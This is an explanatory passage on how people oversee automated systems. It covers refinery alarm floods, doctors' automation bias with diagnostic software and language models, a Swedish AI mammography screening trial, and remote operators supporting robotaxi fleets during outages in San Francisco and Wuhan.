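On the morning of 20 September 2022, a pipe fitting broke and leaked naphtha. Operators shut down one unit and bypassed another, the coker gas plant, but kept the main crude oil tower running. The tower was unstable for much of the day. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the control console for this part of the refinery received 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds.

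The night shift then removed all the light crude oil from the feed, which upset the tower again. A drum that collects naphtha from the top of the tower began to overfill, and the operators tried to make room in it.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 | An operator opens a valve to send naphtha from the drum to a second tower, in the coker gas plant. The outlet at the bottom of that tower has been shut since 1:30 |
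| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the second tower |
| 6:06 | An operator "shelves" both alarms, which temporarily removes them from the screen |
| 6:09 | The second tower overflows through the bypass into the fuel gas drum, which normally holds only gas for the furnaces and boilers |
| 6:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarms sound |
| 6:16–6:17 | An operator radios workers outside to check the drum, and they start to drain it |
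| 6:30 | An alarm for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas drum sounds 22 times in a minute |
| 6:46 | Naphtha that the brothers have released onto the ground catches fire |
| 7:04 | An operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

The console received 55 alarms between the fuel gas drum's first alarm and the radio call. The operators responded to that first alarm, but they treated the drum as the problem and had the workers drain it "as fast as you guys can" while naphtha was still pouring in. The high-flow alarm pointed to the source and was probably the best clue they had. It was also the most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes, but an alarm that repeats every three seconds looks like a nuisance, and CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

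A gas detector near the drum also went into alarm at about 6:30. A configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, so the horn sounded only outside. Operators inside would have had to notice the detector's reading on their display.

The CSB concluded that operators with fewer alarms might have traced the naphtha and closed the valve in time. That is plausible, but they had other disadvantages. Naphtha had taken the same route into the same drum in 2019, and the company had not properly told the control room operators about it. In 2016 planners had also dropped a safeguard that would have protected the brothers however many alarms were sounding, by automatically closing a valve when the second tower's level got too high.

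### Removing, ranking and delaying alarms

The first remedy is to delete alarms that nobody needs. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action. A message that a pump has started as planned requires no action, so it belongs in a log. Engineers use the term rationalisation for checking every alarm against such a definition.

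Hospitals can do something similar by changing the default settings on their monitors. At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) widened the heart rate limits, silenced minor alarms that reset themselves, and required staff to respond to the rest. Audible alarms on the trial ward fell by 89%, and the team reported no harm from missed events. A drop that large can't be a fluke, but a before-and-after comparison on one ward is too small to rule out a rare death.

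Ranking alarms by importance helps an operator choose among a few alarms. At Toledo, the fuel gas drum's alarm had a high-priority colour, but the response still took six or seven minutes.

Two simple settings reduce repeated alarms. A delay holds the alarm back until the condition has lasted a set time. A deadband makes an alarm clear at a different value from the one that triggers it. For example, a tank alarm that sounds at 80% full might not clear until the level drops to 77%, so ripples around 80% cannot set it off repeatedly. Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the ignored and ineffective alarms in their intensive care unit, and a 19-second delay two-thirds. These delays would also hold back every true alarm, which matters little for a slow drift in blood pressure but a great deal for a stopped heart.

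The CSB believed that delays and deadbands would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The board's own figures suggest that there would still have been a flood even without repeated alarms. In the last 75 minutes, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced 47% of them. If each of the six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. If all 203 had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 every ten minutes.

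### Suppressing alarms

To get below that level, the system has to withhold some true alarms. When a compressor stops, for instance, the pressures and flows around it fall and set off their own alarms, which give the operator no new information. Logical suppression hides these alarms while the alarm for their cause is active. State-based alarming changes the alarm settings to match the state of the equipment, so a unit in shutdown does not raise low-flow alarms.

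Both methods rely on engineers to predict which alarms will be redundant. A low-flow alarm after a compressor trip is usually redundant, but it may occasionally indicate a burst pipe. An automatic rule can silence an alarm that is still needed, as on Air France 447, where the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

Shelving lets the operator choose which alarms to silence, and the operator may be under pressure. The two alarms shelved at Toledo were true and concerned the tower that overflowed three minutes later. They had already been sounding for 13 minutes and nobody had closed the valve, so leaving them on might have changed nothing. But shelving removed the reminder just as it became most useful. Some systems forbid shelving safety alarms or limit how long shelving lasts. At Toledo the maximum was 12 hours, a whole shift. A better rule for a filling vessel would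 bring the alarm back if the level kept rising.

### Filters that learn from data

Software can also learn from past records which alarms to withhold. The same arithmetic applies to this filter as to the alarm. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the false alarms in the earlier example, but also 2% of the true ones. The share of alarms that are true rises from 9% to 49%, which operators would certainly notice. They would be less likely to notice that missed faults had risen from one to three in every 100,000 checks.

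One way to filter alarms is to require more evidence before raising one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses this for systems that flag people whose records match a profile. Requiring each extra matching feature reduces false flags, but beyond a certain number the system also starts to miss real targets. Another way is "snoozing", which silences repeat notifications for a time after the first. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) reports that this can often raise the share of true alarms significantly without missing any more events. Snoozing suits cases where the first notification is the useful one, unlike the high-flow alarm at Toledo, which stayed useful until somebody understood it.

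A detector with a low error rate can still cause frequent interruptions. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a detector that warns drivers of hidden hazards. Its designers set the threshold to keep false positives within 1% of the short stretches of recording it judged, and at that setting it produced 58 false alarms an hour. The test had only about six minutes of hazard-free recording, so that rate is based on six alarms and could be well off. Still, alarms per hour is the right thing to measure, because it shows how often a driver would be interrupted.

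### Target rates

The process industries have had numerical targets for alarms since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a group of plant owners, first published its guide, EEMUA 191. The American standard is the International Society of Automation's ISA 18.2, and the international one is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). A common target for normal running is about one alarm every ten minutes. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and under ISA 18.2 a console should be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days.

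Averaging over a month is a weakness, because a console could overwhelm one shift for seven hours, about 1% of the month, and still meet the target if it was quiet the rest of the time. Toledo's console was within the ISA targets in most months of 2022. EEMUA's guidance for the period after an upset is more useful. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with and more than 100 as definitely excessive. Toledo's night shift had between 24 and 281 alarms per ten minutes.

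CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, such as a maximum peak rate. The board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA agreed and supplied a timetable, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025. EEMUA issued a fourth edition of its guide in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The Toledo refinery, now under another owner, measures floods daily and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on the refinery states that rationalisation has "significantly improved" the console's alarms but gives no figures, and only another major upset will show how well the changes work.

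Operators can also end an alarm flood by stopping the process that is causing it. Investigators of both refinery accidents thought staff should have done this hours earlier. But shutting down a refinery is expensive and has its own risks, so the decision is hard for an operator to make during a flood. The CSB wanted the refinery to give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work and to train them to use it during alarm floods. A plant could go further and set an alarm rate at which operators must stop the process.

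## Following wrong advice from diagnostic software

Diagnostic software may mark a spot on an X-ray or suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor usually considers every case and decides what to do. The doctor therefore stays involved throughout and doesn't have to take over suddenly, as a pilot sometimes does. This is a good safeguard as long as the doctor still disagrees with the software when it is wrong.

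Automation bias can weaken a doctor's oversight of diagnostic software in two ways. The doctor may accept a wrong finding, or may miss something because the software did not flag it. Unlike a false finding, which the doctor can examine, an omission leaves no sign that there is anything to look for.

### Accepting a wrong finding

The best-known experiment on the first error dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review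 of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the advice was correct, so experience mattered mainly when the advice was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

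The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in practice, because a real product would make far fewer mistakes and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares wrong advice with correct advice, which presumably helped, so the loss would be smaller when measured against reading without advice. Wrong advice can still be worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, it lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

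Experts did better in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to show that experts are immune to the software's errors.

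Wrong advice from people may mislead doctors just as easily as wrong advice from software. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so warning doctors to distrust computers may not address the problem.

### Missing what the software does not flag

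Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they judged 60 examinations with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they used it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

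False marks did not do the same harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that when the AI had flagged a mammogram without cancer, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. This is almost the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues found. The form of the advice may explain the difference, because a reader can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, while a BI-RADS rating covers the whole examination.

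Software may help readers overall even if it makes them more likely to miss its errors. Suppose a reader working alone would catch 75 of 100 cancers, and the software flags 90. If the reader now catches only 39% of the ten the software missed, or about four, matching the earlier total requires catching 71 of the 90 flagged cancers. That is 79%, which seems achievable with the cancers marked. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that, a week after the eye-tracking study, the same journal published one in which AI raised the detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible because the eye-tracking result concerns cases the AI missed, while the later one covers all cases.

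### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can produce a complete diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking it may take as much thought as making the diagnosis unaided. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

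Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three cases, they lowered the average by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation may have been larger. All participants had received the training, so the trial shows that it wasn't enough but cannot show how much it helped.

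A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by running an AI assistant in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while the assistant listened and listed possible diagnoses. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points may be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

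The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favored the assistant, because the unaided doctors had no reference material. One of the three researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

The doctors who benefit most from advice may also be the least able to reject bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from the models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

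There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

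### Answers that leave out a hazard

A language model can also mislead a doctor by omitting a finding, even if all its statements are true. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, their answers included the life-threatening one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When instructed to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the other finding in any scenario.

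The last instruction fairly explains the models' omissions, but the others do not, because a doctor who asks a colleague about a nodule would still expect to hear about a collapsed lung. People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. A doctor who asks only about the nodule is probably already concentrating on it, and an answer that covers only the nodule gives the doctor no reason to look elsewhere.

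Shin tested models on scenarios built from templates, with no doctors involved, so the effect on patients is inferred. The gap ranged from minimal to complete across seven models, and one leading model reliably reported the hazards, so a hospital would need to test the model it intends to use.

One remedy is to have a separate model review each case with an open question. In 24 scenarios, this restored every omitted finding. The result is promising, but the test was small. A reviewer that missed one finding in ten would still score 24 out of 24 about 8% of the time. A doctor can also ask the open question before the narrow one.

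### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that doctors and software can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme that randomised 105,934 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

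*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Standard |
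|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be chance, as the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than the preset margin of 20%, and it reduced mammogram reading by 44%. That reduction is a major gain for a service short of radiologists, even if missed cancers did not fall.

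Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but it did not measure deaths or overtreatment.

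The workflow may account for much of the success. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists first read each mammogram without the software's marks and turned the marks on only at the end, so the marks could add to a search the radiologist had already made. The second reader examined only the highest-risk group, which had contained 87–90% of screen-detected cancers in earlier studies. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

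However, the radiologists saw the risk score from the start, so even their first look was not independent. This was deliberate. Hernström and colleagues describe it as introducing a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists readier to suspect cancer in high-risk mammograms and slower to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The bias helps only when the score is right. If a mammogram showing cancer gets a low score, a single radiologist reads it expecting to find nothing, much as in the eye-tracking study. The interval cancer results suggest that any cancers missed this way did not outweigh the gains, but some may still have been missed.

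MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show which feature caused the difference in results. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team is running the software on the standard group's mammograms (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). This should show whether knowing the risk score changed how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk mammograms.

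Software has also helped in colonoscopy. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when using AI and 40.4% when working without it. However, the doctors in the Polish study found fewer adenomas when they later worked without AI.

### Whether the doctor's review adds accuracy

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors alone, GPT-4 alone and doctors using GPT-4. The study randomised 50 physicians to work through six written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

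On these cases, the physicians made the software's answers worse. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. If they dismissed good advice, they made the opposite mistake from the physicians in the Pakistan trial, who accepted bad advice.

Both mistakes affect whether a review is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *a* the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overrules, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects. The accuracy of the two together is:

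*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pa*. For a doctor who overrules 5% of the software's correct answers, the break-even points are:

| Software's accuracy | Share of its errors the doctor must correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | Impossible |

The same doctor can therefore reduce the total number of errors when using mediocre software but increase it when using excellent software. Doctors need to know which answers to doubt. General advice to be more sceptical may not help, because it is likely to raise *a* as well as *c*.

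The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A doctor who catches a few fatal mistakes may be worth keeping even if overall accuracy falls somewhat. Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting the patient, so Goh and colleagues' result does not show that GPT-4 would outperform physicians in a clinic.

In MASAI, the radiologists' review prevented false alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scores were in the top 1% or so, although they were instructed to recall all but the obvious false positives. If they had recalled all 3,800 women with a score of 10, they would have recalled more than three times as many women as they did.

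In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read screening mammograms with and without AI, and the software alone did better than the radiologists using it. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School noted this in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. He suggested that software could clear a quarter or a third of screening cases without a radiologist. That would save time where review adds least, but nobody would be able to spot a cancer among the cleared cases.

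### An independent first reading

If a doctor forms an opinion before seeing the software's result, that result cannot sway the doctor's search for signs of disease. The strictest version of this approach uses the software as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement worked better than conventional reading.

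Hiding the software's opinion may also reduce its benefit. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which AI and a single radiologist found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists did, and one of these studies used this kind of discussion. The increase in MASAI was 29%. They suggest that MASAI may have done better because its radiologists could use the AI's information while reading, though they note that the software was different. MASAI's compromise, in which radiologists look at the images without the AI's marks and then with them, is a sensible default until a trial compares the arrangements using the same software.

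### Displayed uncertainty

Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested a similar approach with 72 physicians who had AI training. They received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

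This is direct evidence for a remedy, which is rare in this field, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models, which can probably detect a planted error more easily than a mistake that language models tend to share. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and might make doctors trust it more.

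### Explanations

An explanation should let a doctor find the flaw in a wrong answer, but it may also make the answer more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found signs of both effects in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

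| Format of the advice | Gain over radiologists working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

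Radiologists accepted the ranked list's wrong first choice more than twice as often as they accepted wrong answers in the other formats, even though the list resembles the way doctors normally weigh up possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, partly because GPT-4 was more accurate in that format. On cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The acceptance rates are based on only four to seven wrong answers per format, and these did not all come from the same cases.

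Explanations therefore need testing in the exact form doctors will see. Many image-reading systems produce an explanation after reaching an answer, and Sánchez warns that such explanations only approximate what the system did. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

### Planted test cases

A hospital can also add cases with known answers to the normal workload, some with wrong advice attached, and tell doctors afterwards how they did. This may make doctors more careful, since people in Parasuraman's experiments monitored a computer better when its reliability kept changing. The trials with planted errors do not show whether it would, because they used the errors to measure automation bias rather than to reduce it.

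Planted cases are still useful for measurement. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily tell how often the software is wrong. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

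An audit of that kind tests only the software, while planted cases also test what doctors do with its advice. With only 20 planted cases, the measured share of errors that a doctor catches could be off by about 20 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to rank individuals fairly. With 200 spread across a department, the margin falls to about 7 points. The cases should come from archived scans or invented patients, so that accepting the wrong advice harms no one.

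## One supervisor for many machines

Someone who supports driverless cars from an office usually sees a car only when its software requests help, whereas a doctor who uses diagnostic software still sees every patient. If a car is stuck, nobody on board can take over, and the person in the office may have dozens of other cars to help.

### Driving, advising and monitoring from a distance

In **remote driving**, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a radio link. In **remote assistance**, the vehicle keeps driving itself and a person gives it information or advice, such as a suggested path around an obstacle. In **fleet monitoring**, staff watch the whole service and can send cars away from a fire or suspend operations.

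Remote driving requires one person's full attention and a fast link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 45 mph travels 6 metres in that time. Companies disclosed average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Nearly all the companies rule out remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to its letter to the senator.

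Delay matters less for advice, because the vehicle checks the advice before acting on it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely, and make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway if nobody answers. These checks can fail. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

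### How many vehicles one person can serve

Roboticists call this number "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run unaided before its performance drops too far. If *NT* is the neglect time and *IT* is the time each request takes, the formula discussed in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* is:

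*N* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

While one vehicle runs unaided, the operator has time for *NT*/*IT* requests from other vehicles, and the "+ 1" counts the vehicle itself. If each vehicle runs unaided for 30 minutes (*NT*) and each request takes one minute (*IT*), one person can serve 31 vehicles. If a shared disturbance such as a storm cuts the unaided time to five minutes, the number falls to 6.

An operator with 31 vehicles has no spare time and can keep up only if requests arrive exactly a minute apart. If they arrive at random, some overlap and form a queue. The waits below come from a standard queueing model in which the time a vehicle runs unaided and the time a request takes to handle both vary randomly.

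| One operator with | Average unaided time | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 31 vehicles, requests evenly spaced | 30 min | None |
| 20 vehicles, requests at random | 30 min | 1.3 min |
| 31 vehicles, requests at random | 30 min | 4 min |
| 31 vehicles, requests at random, shared disturbance | 5 min | 25 min |

In the last row the operator works without a break but answers only one request a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer every 31 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, gets help for one and stands still for 25.

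Operators who share a queue can handle random peaks in requests, because whoever is free takes the next one. Sharing a queue does not help much when the same event affects every vehicle, because all the operators are busy at once.

Researchers disagree about whether the formula is too cautious or too generous. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, using mathematics and simulations, that the largest team one person can manage is always at least as large as the formula's figure. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate team size. They argue that fan-out depends partly on how long the operator thinks a robot can cope alone, as well as on how long it can. Treating the formula's figure as an upper limit is safer for a service on public roads.

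### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog.

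Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. But cars that asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals waited for the answer, some of them in the middle of traffic.

The company at first claimed that its figures on stoppages were confidential, then disclosed some of them. In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for other reasons such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

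The total amount of work does not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of an agent's time, the work would have totaled about 117 hours. Seventy agents, roughly the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026, could have finished it in an hour and 40 minutes. The requests must therefore have been bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or gone to a smaller group of agents. The third explanation is possible because Waymo matches each request to an agent certified for that type, but the company has not published enough to confirm it or rule it out.

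San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone to reach Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 31 calls from dispatchers to the company's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew, although the city had already sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The cars' own sensors could not have detected the fire, so this was a failure of fleet monitoring.

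The two accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo's filing describes no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but at about 2:20 p.m. firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the Saturday before. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

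Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because stopping when unsure is sensible for one car, and only the company could see that hundreds of cars were about to do it together. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., when cars still had to park or return to their depots. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Staff who handle each request separately would not see that order.

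Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking the area is a better remedy than extra staff alone, because it lengthens the unaided time when a power cut would otherwise shorten it. Without it, the company in the earlier example would need about five times as many operators. But the remedy is specific to power cuts. Advice from an operator cannot move a car with a flat battery, and in July 2026 Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

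The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them with local agencies. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for mandatory backup staff. A California law gives companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

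### Wuhan: losing the link

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company, stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some were in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

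Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions, though police reported no injuries.

If that account is right, the cars in Wuhan could not reach their remote agents, so having more agents would not have prevented the stoppage. In San Francisco, the link worked but the agents were overloaded. In both cities, a fallback designed for a single car blocked roads when many cars used it at once.

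China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*), but authorisation was in force again by July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). A draft national standard completed in June requires cars to cope on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This addresses the cause directly, because a car that can still detect the road does not need to stop in the middle of it.

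### What companies disclose about staffing

All seven companies in Markey's report refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once.

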